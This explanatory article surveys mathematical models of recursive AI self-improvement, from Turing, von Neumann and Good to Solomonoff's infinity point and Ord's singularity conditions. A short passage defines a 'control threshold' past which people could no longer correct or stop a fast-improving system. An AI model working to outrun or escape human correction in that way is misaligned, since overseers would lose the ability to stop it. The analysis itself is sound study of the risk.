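# Exponential models of AI self-improvement and the threshold at which control is lost

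## What does it mean for a program to multiply its own power?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build the next. Mathematicians began to speculate in the 1940s about whether such a process would fade out, continue steadily or speed up. Researchers now have a family of simple mathematical models for working out which of these would happen under a given set of assumptions. They also use the models in arguments about safety, because a system that improves fast enough, or far enough, might become impossible for anyone to correct or stop.

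The simplest case is a program that writes its own successor. Suppose the successor is 10% better at everything, including writing successors. It writes a third program that is 10% better again, and so on. After ten rounds the newest program is about 2.6 times as good as the first, rather than twice as good, because each 10% applies to all the earlier gains as well. After fifty rounds it is about 117 times as good.

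A few terms make this easier to handle. Program power, written A, is a number that stands for how much a program can do, including how well it can improve programs. The improvement factor, m, is the number that multiplies A in one round; in the example it is 1.1. If m stays the same, a program that starts at A₀ reaches Aₙ = A₀ × mⁿ after n rounds. There is no clock in this yet. The generation time, T, supplies one: it is how long a full round takes, with all the writing, training and testing that a new version needs. From m and T follows the doubling time, D, which is the time program power takes to double:

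D = T × ln 2 / ln m

With m = 1.1, the program's power doubles in about 7.3 rounds. That is a little over seven months if a round takes a month, and a little over seven years if it takes a year.

The phrase "including at writing successors" can be read in several ways. On the most modest reading, the better program again manages a 10% gain, because its extra skill only offsets the greater difficulty of improving a better program. But the extra skill could also make each gain larger than the last (10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on), which would make the tenth successor about 4.4 times as good as the first program. Or the gain could stay at 10% while the rounds get shorter. The set-up also allows the gains to shrink. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a chain of AIs, each slightly more capable than the last, ends in superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological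 Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Chalmers explicitly stated the assumption his argument depends on, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI.

That assumption can fail even for a program that works on its own code. Yampolskiy gives the example of applying an optimiser, a program that makes human-written code run faster, to itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. This is because each pass makes the optimiser faster but no better at finding improvements.

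Yampolskiy reserves "recursive" for systems that get better at getting better, and adds that such systems would in theory escape diminishing returns. This definition presupposes an answer to the most contested question, which is whether the gains grow or shrink. The looser usage, in which each system helps to build the next, leaves that question open. It also covers the case where human researchers do part of the work, which Yampolskiy calls indirect.

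### What gets better

"10% better at everything" combines different kinds of gains. A program may run faster, taking the same steps in less time, for instance on quicker chips. It may do the same work with less compute (the hardware and running time it needs), so its owners can run eleven copies instead of ten. Or it may think better and solve problems that its predecessor would have failed to solve however long it ran. Yampolskiy similarly distinguishes solving the same problems faster or with fewer resources from having greater intelligence, and thinks that greater intelligence is what people mainly want from self-improving software.

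Most of the models represent all of this with a single number, A. That's reasonable up to a point, because one kind of gain can often be turned into another. Spare compute, for example, can run more copies or more experiments. But this isn't always possible. If a program lacks the idea that a proof needs, a hundred copies of it may lack the idea too. Even efficiency alone may not fit a single percentage, because the saving can depend on the size of the problem. A program that sorts a list by comparing every item with every other needs about a million steps for a thousand items, while a cleverer method needs about ten thousand, a hundredfold saving. For a list of ten items, the same change saves only a factor of three.

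Yampolskiy points out that a change to general-purpose software may raise its performance in one field and lower it in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement. A claim that A has doubled therefore means little until someone says what A measures. The models can still be useful without a perfect measure, but two people who use the same equation for different purposes may be talking about different quantities.

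### The first versions of the threshold

The arithmetic so far applies only if the chain gets going. Early writers on the subject cared more about whether it would, and several thought that depended on a threshold.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing came to the idea through an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on calculating machines, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also drew a comparison with an atomic pile, as a nuclear reactor was then called. In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical",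 meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, one idea may produce a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He considered animal minds clearly subcritical, and asked whether anyone could make a machine that was not.

Whether the process stops depends on how many new ideas each idea leads to. If the average is 0.9, one idea leads to a total of ten, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10), and then the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the total grows without limit.

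An idea corresponds to an improvement here, so Turing's question becomes whether one improvement leads to another at least as large. The improvement factor m doesn't measure this, so the threshold isn't m = 1. A factor above 1 only means that the latest program is better than the one before. Suppose the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time. The improvement factor is above 1 in every round, but the total gain never reaches 22%.

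Turing described the comparison and the paragraph after it as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as convincing arguments. He was also writing about ideas in a mind, not about machines that design machines.

In a December 1949 lecture, not published until 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described two conflicting observations about machines that build machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a builder generally seems to need a full description of the product plus rules for making it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over evolutionary time they have produced descendants far more complex than themselves.

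His solution was a construction that von Neumann had outlined in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948. One machine builds any object for which it has a description, using parts that float around it. Another machine copies descriptions. A controller has the first machine build the object and the second copy its description, then puts the copy inside the new object and releases it. If the assembly holds a description of itself, it builds a duplicate that can do the same. If the description also includes some further machine, the assembly builds that too.

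Von Neumann concluded that a machine below some minimum level of "complication" can build only machines simpler than itself. By complication he meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations can be, "the potentiality to do things", which is close to program power. Above that level, he said in 1949, the building process can, "if properly arranged", become explosive, with each machine building others more complex and more capable than itself. Using the crudest measure of complication, the number of elementary parts, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions. He added that nobody yet knew how to define or measure complication properly.

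The construction proves only that a machine can build its equal, which is less than the word "explosive" suggests. Von Neumann acknowledged that to build something more complex, the machine needs a correspondingly larger set of instructions. Those instructions need a source. His sketch allows arbitrary changes to them, like mutations in a gene, but includes no machine that works out a better design. It also has no equivalent of the generation time, so it provides no basis for estimating how fast an explosion would go.

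In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) considered machines that design better machines. Once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to designing a better one, and he thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half.

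In 1962, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described the steps. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce that of a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares progress with the past and doesn't require the growth rate to keep rising, as runaway growth does in the mathematical models. Good also considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling, and thought it more likely than not that there was none.

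The version that people usually quote comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. If people can design an ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, then it can presumably design something better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

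Most of the argument's force comes from the definition, but the last step needs more support. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better, how soon or at what cost, and everything Good had established up to that point is consistent with the chain of halving gains. He then made a judgement about cost. He thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, double the money would buy ultraintelligence. This is a guess about how steeply ability rises with spending, and later modellers have devoted much of their effort to trying to replace it with numbers.

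Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the threshold in a September 1966 article, partly reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine should lack either, but the programs of the day did not quite meet this threshold. The ones he described in the original issue, Scientific American's *Information* (1966), played checkers or answered geometric analogy questions at about the level of a tenth-grade pupil. He thought existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is the software equivalent of von Neumann's lower range.

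Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He found it hard to say how close the threshold was, but expected that the world would not be the same once it was crossed. The reprint omits Minsky's sentence about the threshold, but Yampolskiy quotes it.

### Self-sustaining and out of control

Minsky wrote that the presence of intellectually superior beings would change human life utterly, whether or not people could keep some sort of control over the machines. He was right to treat control as a separate question from whether improvement sustains itself, which depends on how one gain affects the next. Control also depends on how soon people notice a problem, how long they take to decide, and whether their means of stopping the system still works. The control threshold is the level of power or speed beyond which people can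 no longer reliably correct or stop the system.

The 10% program's improvement sustains itself equally well whether a generation takes a year or a day. But if a committee needs a month to agree on a shutdown, a program with yearly generations will most likely still be the version the committee started to discuss. With daily generations, the program will be about seventeen times as powerful as when the discussion began.

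People can also lose control without an explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world. In Butler's account, people themselves keep improving the machines, and the change takes ages. A self-improving program might also multiply its power a thousandfold and then level off. Its improvement would be subcritical in Turing's sense, but people might still be unable to stop it.

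## What does the arithmetic of repeated improvement predict?

In the simplest case, the improvement factor m and the generation time T stay the same from round to round, and growth is exponential. A program that gains 10% a month is roughly three times as good after one year and nearly ten times as good after two.

The doubling time depends on both how much a round achieves (m) and how long it takes (T). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of these feedback loops, gives the example of a loop that doubles its input every second, which has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Which loop a program is in matters little while m and T stay fixed, but it matters a great deal once either starts to change, because bigger gains and shorter rounds have different effects.

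### Gains that grow or shrink

Suppose the first round gives 10%, and each later round gives c times the proportional gain of the round before. It is easiest to apply this gain ratio, c, to logarithms, because the logarithms of successive improvement factors add up. With c = 0.5, the second factor is then the square root of 1.1, a gain of 4.9%, and the third is a gain of 2.4%. (Halving the percentages themselves gives almost the same result.) If m is the factor for the first round, then

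Aₙ = A₀ × m^(1 + c + c² + ... + cⁿ⁻¹)

The exponent is the number of full-strength rounds that the n actual rounds are equivalent to. When c is below 1, the exponent never exceeds 1/(1 − c). For c = 0.5 the limit is two rounds, so the program never exceeds 1.1² = 1.21 times its starting power, however long it keeps going. For c = 0.9 the limit is ten rounds, or about 2.6 times the starting power. When c is exactly 1, the exponent is n and growth is exponential. When c is above 1, the exponent itself grows exponentially.

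| Gain ratio c | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| 0.99 | 2.49 | 5.67 | 43 | about 13,800 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 6.73 | 117 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.57 | 235 | about 10⁴⁸ | no limit |

So the threshold is c = 1. This is Turing's critical size again, with logarithmic gains in place of ideas.

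The threshold is sharp in the long run but very hard to see early on. After ten rounds, a program with c = 0.99 is 2.49 times as good as at the start, and a program with c = 1 is 2.59 times as good. That difference is too small for a rough measure of program power to detect, yet only the first program will level off. Levelling off may also be less reassuring than it sounds, since the c = 0.99 program does so at about 13,800 times its starting power. The final level also depends on the size of the first gain. If the first round doubles power instead of adding 10%, a program with c = 0.9 levels off at 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times its starting power.

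If the gain ratio c isn't constant, gains can shrink in every round without the total ever levelling off. A program that adds a tenth of its original power each round gains 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3% and so on, but it eventually passes any given level because c rises towards 1. To show that the process will level off, we therefore have to show that gains fall fast enough, not just that they fall.

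The factor of 10⁴⁸ in the bottom row of the table has no plausible meaning for a computer program, so c could hardly stay at 1.1 for fifty rounds. But if each round takes a month, even this program has finite power on every date, because it has completed only a finite number of rounds.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls the assumption that keeps c from falling below 1 the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, when systems become more intelligent, their capacity to design intelligent systems always rises in proportion.

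Suppose the best system that people can build, AI₁, is 10% more capable than they are. By the thesis, AI₁ is also at least 10% better at design, so the best system it can build is at least 10% better than the best that people can build. Since the best that people can build is AI₁ itself, AI₁ can build an AI₂ at least 10% better than AI₁. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so each system can build one at least 10% better than itself.

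The reasoning is valid, so any doubt must be about the thesis. Chalmers named several ways it might fail: intelligence may have a ceiling, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thought that a 10% gain would, if anything, bring breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger than 10%. As evidence, he pointed to Turing, who designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability seemed to him relatively small.

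The philosopher Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, so it can't show that the ratio will hold through a long chain of improvements. He also doubted that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. He argued that many people in Turing's day were more intelligent than he was but had nothing like his ability as a designer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability are different things. These objections count against the example but don't provide a value for c.

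Thorstad also argued that even a slight decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles, and the arithmetic supports this. Lowering c from 1 to 0.99 reduces power after 100 rounds from about 13,800 times the starting level to about 420 times.

But Chalmers's argument can work even if the thesis holds only over a limited range, as he allowed it might. He gave a hundredfold increase over human intelligence as an example of what superintelligence might require. At a steady 10% a round, that takes 49 rounds. If returns diminish at a constant ratio c, a chain that starts with a 10% gain still reaches a hundredfold increase eventually if c is above about 0.98, and a chain that starts with a doubling does so if c is above about 0.85. Whether diminishing returns refute him therefore depends on how quickly they diminish and how large the first step is.

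The prediction also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. A program that gains a steady 10% per round on the first scale gains a fixed amount per round on the logarithmic scale, so its proportional gains there shrink. A claim that c is above or below 1 therefore has to use a scale that somebody has reason to care about.

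### Rounds that get shorter

Suppose now that the 10% program's gains are all in speed, and that it does all the work in each round itself. If the first round takes a month, the second takes 1/1.1 of a month, the third 1/1.1² of a month, and so on. The times for infinitely many rounds add up to eleven months, so the program passes every finite speed within eleven months, although each round makes it only 10% faster.

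The best-known version of this argument uses doublings. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was debating the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list. Hanson had objected that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that outrunning such a task did not require greater intelligence: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computing hardware doubles in capacity at regular intervals, here every two years.

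Yudkowsky assumed that a doubling takes two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs, those are subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

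so computing power would become infinite four years after AI researchers matched human ones.

In a reply under the same heading the next day, Hanson (1996) argued that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for the claim that it doubles every two subjective years. To illustrate the second point, suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. The calendar times, in years, are 2, 2 × (k/2), 2 × (k/2)² and so on. If k is 1.5, they add up to eight years instead of four. If k is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is merely exponential. If k is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky's claim that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task, no matter how it scaled, was therefore too strong.

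The history of chips gives some idea of k. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while massive increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Spread over two-year doublings, that fall means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. With k = 1.14, the infinite point moves from 4 years to about 4.7, so the growing difficulty of chip research would barely delay Yudkowsky's result. The more doubtful assumption is that researchers who think faster can get everything else done faster too. Much of the effort was money spent on factories and equipment, which wouldn't run faster just because the researchers thought faster.

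In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky returned to the example and was more careful about what it could prove. He distinguished engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guessed that chip speed would double every nineteen months instead of every eighteen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and every seventeen months if they had computers from ten years in the future. This feedback would be very weak. But if the engineers were simulations running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

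He also noted that past data can't show whether progress depends on calendar time or on researchers' working time, because until now the two have passed at the same rate. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec that raises a similar difficulty. In it, people and computers both add to knowledge, and computer performance rises exponentially with knowledge. For a long time people contribute nearly everything, and performance looks like it is following ordinary Moore's law. Later the computers' contribution becomes dominant, and performance reaches infinity at a fixed date.

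Yudkowsky called his scenario unrealistic and did not expect infinite computation. He thought it left out the interesting part of the problem, which is smarter minds, not just faster ones. Chalmers combined speed and intelligence. Suppose each machine can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two subjective years, and that this can continue indefinitely. Then both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

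Nearly all of that growth in intelligence would have to happen in the last day and a half of the four years. By then, ten generations have raised speed about a thousandfold but intelligence only 2.6 times. A hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations, and the machines would have to design and build the 49th in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers acknowledged that physical law rules out an infinite series, but the series becomes unbelievable within a few dozen generations.

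*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the general rule for growth in separate rounds. Power becomes infinite by a fixed date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and power grows without limit over the rounds. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, power can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gain per round.

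### Solomonoff's model

Chalmers and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* both trace the idea of ever-faster doublings to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) predicted that progress in hardware would speed itself up and become infinite at a fixed date. His feedback loop is different, though, because it increases the number of researchers rather than their speed.

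He started from a machine about as good as a person at solving problems in areas such as mathematics and science. Training the first one would cost a great deal, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. As hardware became cheaper, people could add more of these machines to the community of computer scientists, and the larger community would make hardware cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

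dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In Solomonoff's notation, t is time in years, c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together (not the gain ratio), and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both c and x equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1 and prices stay where they started, a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community. A is a constant that determines how fast a community of a given size makes computing cheaper (not program power). Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, about 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, the pace he assumed for his own time.

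To combine the equations, first write the second one as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first by this removes time and leaves dc/dx = R/(Ac), or c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating from c = 1 and x = 1 gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1), so that Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Since Rx is dc/dt,

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates. A community twice as large then grows four times as fast, so it needs half as long to double again. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He put it at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg's survey repeats these figures. Direct integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, but the difference is too small to affect Solomonoff's argument. The infinity point depends only weakly on spending, since a hundredfold cut multiplies the time to reach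 it by less than five.

Solomonoff used the middle case for his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, roughly equivalent to the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years, around 2025, which he took as t = 0. Spending $10 million a year would then mean R = 0.1 and an infinity point about eleven years later. The equations can't show whether machines with human-level ability will exist by then. He thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

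Growth in this case is slow for a long time. The community takes about 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundredfold after about 10.9 years, six weeks before the infinity point. If the machines did nothing to speed up hardware progress, the community would grow only about 4.3-fold in eleven years on the same spending.

Solomonoff warned that infinities like this one usually mean the equations stop being valid near the infinity point. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price falls had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he thought the ones in sight would be enough for several more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, people had only faith based on past performance. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those eleven years very likely. With a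 community a hundred times as large, he expected a century's worth of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, to arrive in a single year.

Even with a finite c of 100, the second equation is hard to satisfy, because the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. That would fail if designing and manufacturing a new kind of chip took longer than two weeks, even if the chip were physically possible.

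Sandberg would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the ordinary growth of the past and present, and he doesn't think a singularity in the equations is a reason to discard it. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity have singularities too, and physicists treat them as marking where the theory stops applying. Solomonoff's second equation fits past growth badly. If an eighteenfold increase in research effort had worked as the equation requires, chips would have been improving eighteen times as fast by 2014 as in 1971. Instead, the extra effort kept the pace roughly constant.

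If each doubling of x takes 14% more research effort than the last, dc/dt eventually grows roughly as c^1.7 instead of c². The model still reaches an infinity point, as it would with any power above 1, but later. Solomonoff suspected that the model underestimated growth. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to communicate mostly in words. He offered no measurements to support this.

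## When does growth fade, stay exponential or run away?

Many models of self-improvement leave out the separate rounds and let program power rise continuously, as Solomonoff's did. The simplest has one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which program power is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly that speed depends on the program's current power. When power doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^p, which is 1.4 for p = 0.5, 2 for p = 1 and 2.8 for p = 1.5.

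To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from A₀ at time zero. For any p other than 1 the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt). Suppose three programs all start with A = 1 and have k = 1 per year, so that they also start at the same speed.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
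|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

For p = 1.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The bracket shrinks to zero at year 2, so the program passes every finite level before then. This is called a finite-time singularity. Every p above 1 produces one, and with A₀ = 1 it occurs at t = 1/((p − 1)k).

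Counting doublings may make it easier to see why. For p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 years and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. For p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. For p = 0.5, the first takes 0.83 years and each later one takes 1.41 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to p = 2.

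When p is below 1, growth fades in the sense that its percentage rate keeps falling, but power still eventually passes every level. It grows as the square of time for p = 0.5 and as the tenth power of time for p = 0.9. By contrast, a chain of rounds with a constant gain ratio below 1 has a ceiling. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), regards the missing ceiling as a by-product of the power law. Slightly more flexible equations can easily level off.

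Long-run outcomes are very different on either side of the threshold at p = 1, but growth just below it can still be fast. With the same starting speed, a millionfold increase takes 7.5 years for p = 1.1, 13.8 years for p = 1, 29.8 years for p = 0.9 and about two thousand years for p = 0.5. So in practice, a program with p = 0.9 is much closer to one that runs away than to one with p = 0.5.

### What the exponent assumes about research

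One way to derive p is to model research explicitly. Let R be the total research done so far, and suppose that a self-improving system does research at a rate equal to its current power, so dR/dt = A. Suppose also that A = R^α. Each unit of research then adds the same amount of power if α is 1, and less than the unit before it if α is below 1.

Differentiating A = R^α gives dA/dt = αR^(α−1) × A. Replacing R with A^(1/α) turns this into

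dA/dt = αA^(2 − 1/α)

so the growth exponent is p = 2 − 1/α. When α is 1, p is also 1 and growth is exponential. When α is 0.5, p is 0 and power rises in a straight line, even though the system does research faster and faster. When α is 0.9, power grows roughly as the ninth power of time. In this model, then, any diminishing returns at all rule out exponential growth, however slight they are.

How strongly this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on what we mean by constant returns. In the model with α = 1, each discovery adds a fixed amount to the system's power. But discoveries in software often save a percentage instead. For example, a trick might cut a program's running time by a tenth whether the program was fast or slow to begin with. If each unit of research raises power by a fixed percentage, then A = e^(aR) for some constant a, and the same steps give dA/dt = aA², so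 p is 2 and there is a singularity. Both assumptions sound like "no diminishing returns", but they lead to opposite conclusions. We can't tell from the mathematics which is right, so economists have tried to measure the returns to real research.

The pace k matters as well as the exponent. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in *Singularity Skepticism 2*, a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner will never experience a "wealth explosion". Computing power has grown much faster, doubling about every 18 months and increasing roughly ten-billion-fold. Felten thought this growth had been a big deal but had not changed the nature of human existence. People don't value computing power for its own sake, and each doubling has done less for things they do value, such as health.

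The savings account and the chips both have p = 1, with k about 0.01 and 0.46 per year respectively. If k is small, even runaway growth can be slow for a long time. With p = 1.5 and k = 0.01, the singularity is 200 years away, and power only quadruples in the first century. Conversely, Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. People would then face a decade of progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous in itself.

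Felten also objected to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines. He thought the ability to design better machines might rise only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. If A is the machine's intelligence, dA/dt is then proportional to log A, and after a long time T, A has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He based this on computer chess, where ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while computing power and the performance of the underlying algorithms grew exponentially. He said nobody could know whether machine design is like chess, but his background in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, made it seem very plausible to him.

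### Runaway growth without a singularity

When the equation is a power law, there is no intermediate case between exponential growth and a singularity. Growth is exponential at p = 1, but at p = 1.001 power becomes infinite by a finite date. Ord shows that intermediate cases are possible with other equations.

He starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of improvement can depend on power in any way. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up the times for all the small gains from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

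t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

Power becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if this integral is finite, and the integral's value is that date. Ord calls a finite value the blow-up condition. He also requires f to stay positive at every level of power, since otherwise the program would stop improving at some level. Runaway growth requires less, only that the growth rate f(A)/A eventually exceeds every fixed value.

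Ord's main example meets the weaker requirement and fails the stronger one:

dA/dt = A ln A

The growth rate here is ln A, which rises without limit, so growth is eventually faster than any exponential. Even so, power does not become infinite in finite time. When power is 2ⁿ, the next doubling takes ln((n + 1)/n), or roughly 1/n. Successive doublings take about 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit. For p = 1.5, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so the total is finite.

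The exact solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. A program that starts at A = 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. After five years A has 45 digits, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks such an equation could describe a real process. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying the number of researchers by each one's contribution gives A log A. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form, with the same reasoning, in a 2003 exchange. Kurzweil preferred it because it avoided infinity, and he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

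Still, the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this type. It includes A log A and A log A log(log A), which gives a triple exponential, but A(log A)² already has a singularity. Growth could easily fall below this range if researchers get in each other's way or ideas become harder to find. Ord says he would treat this intermediate case as a footnote if continuous equations were all that mattered.

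Other writers had already distinguished runaway growth from a singularity. Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post of his series, that growth faster than exponential need not be singular. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) reserves the word "singularity" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, distinguishing it from very fast growth that approaches infinity only as time approaches infinity. Ord adds an argument for expecting the non-singular case, based on the fact that improvements come in rounds.

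### Why rounds of fixed length can't produce a singularity

A continuous equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback has a delay. In Ord's example of a microphone thirty metres from a loudspeaker, the squeal builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, but the equivalent steps in AI research may last months or years.

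If a program's power A follows the equation dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at the start and time in years, then A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. If the program instead improves once a year, adding A² each time, its power goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After one year, when the equation gives infinity, its power is only 2. If it improves every month and adds a twelfth of A² each time, its power after one year is 6.9. Shorter rounds give larger numbers, but with rounds of any fixed length, the program's power is always finite.

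However steeply the gains rise, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount.

This is one case of Ord's theorem that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains have no limit. He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition.

1. Suppose the lengths have no finite total. Then any date we choose comes after only finitely many completed rounds, and power is finite on that date.
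2. Suppose the lengths have a finite total but the gains also do. Then power has a ceiling, and infinitely many rounds can't take it any higher.
3. Suppose the lengths have a finite total, t*, and the gains have none. Choose any level, as high as you like. Some round takes the program past it, and that round finishes before t*, because infinitely many others still have to fit in. The program therefore passes every level before t*.

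Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop has no singularity despite its enormous gains, because its rounds don't shrink quite fast enough, while the second has one despite its tiny gains.

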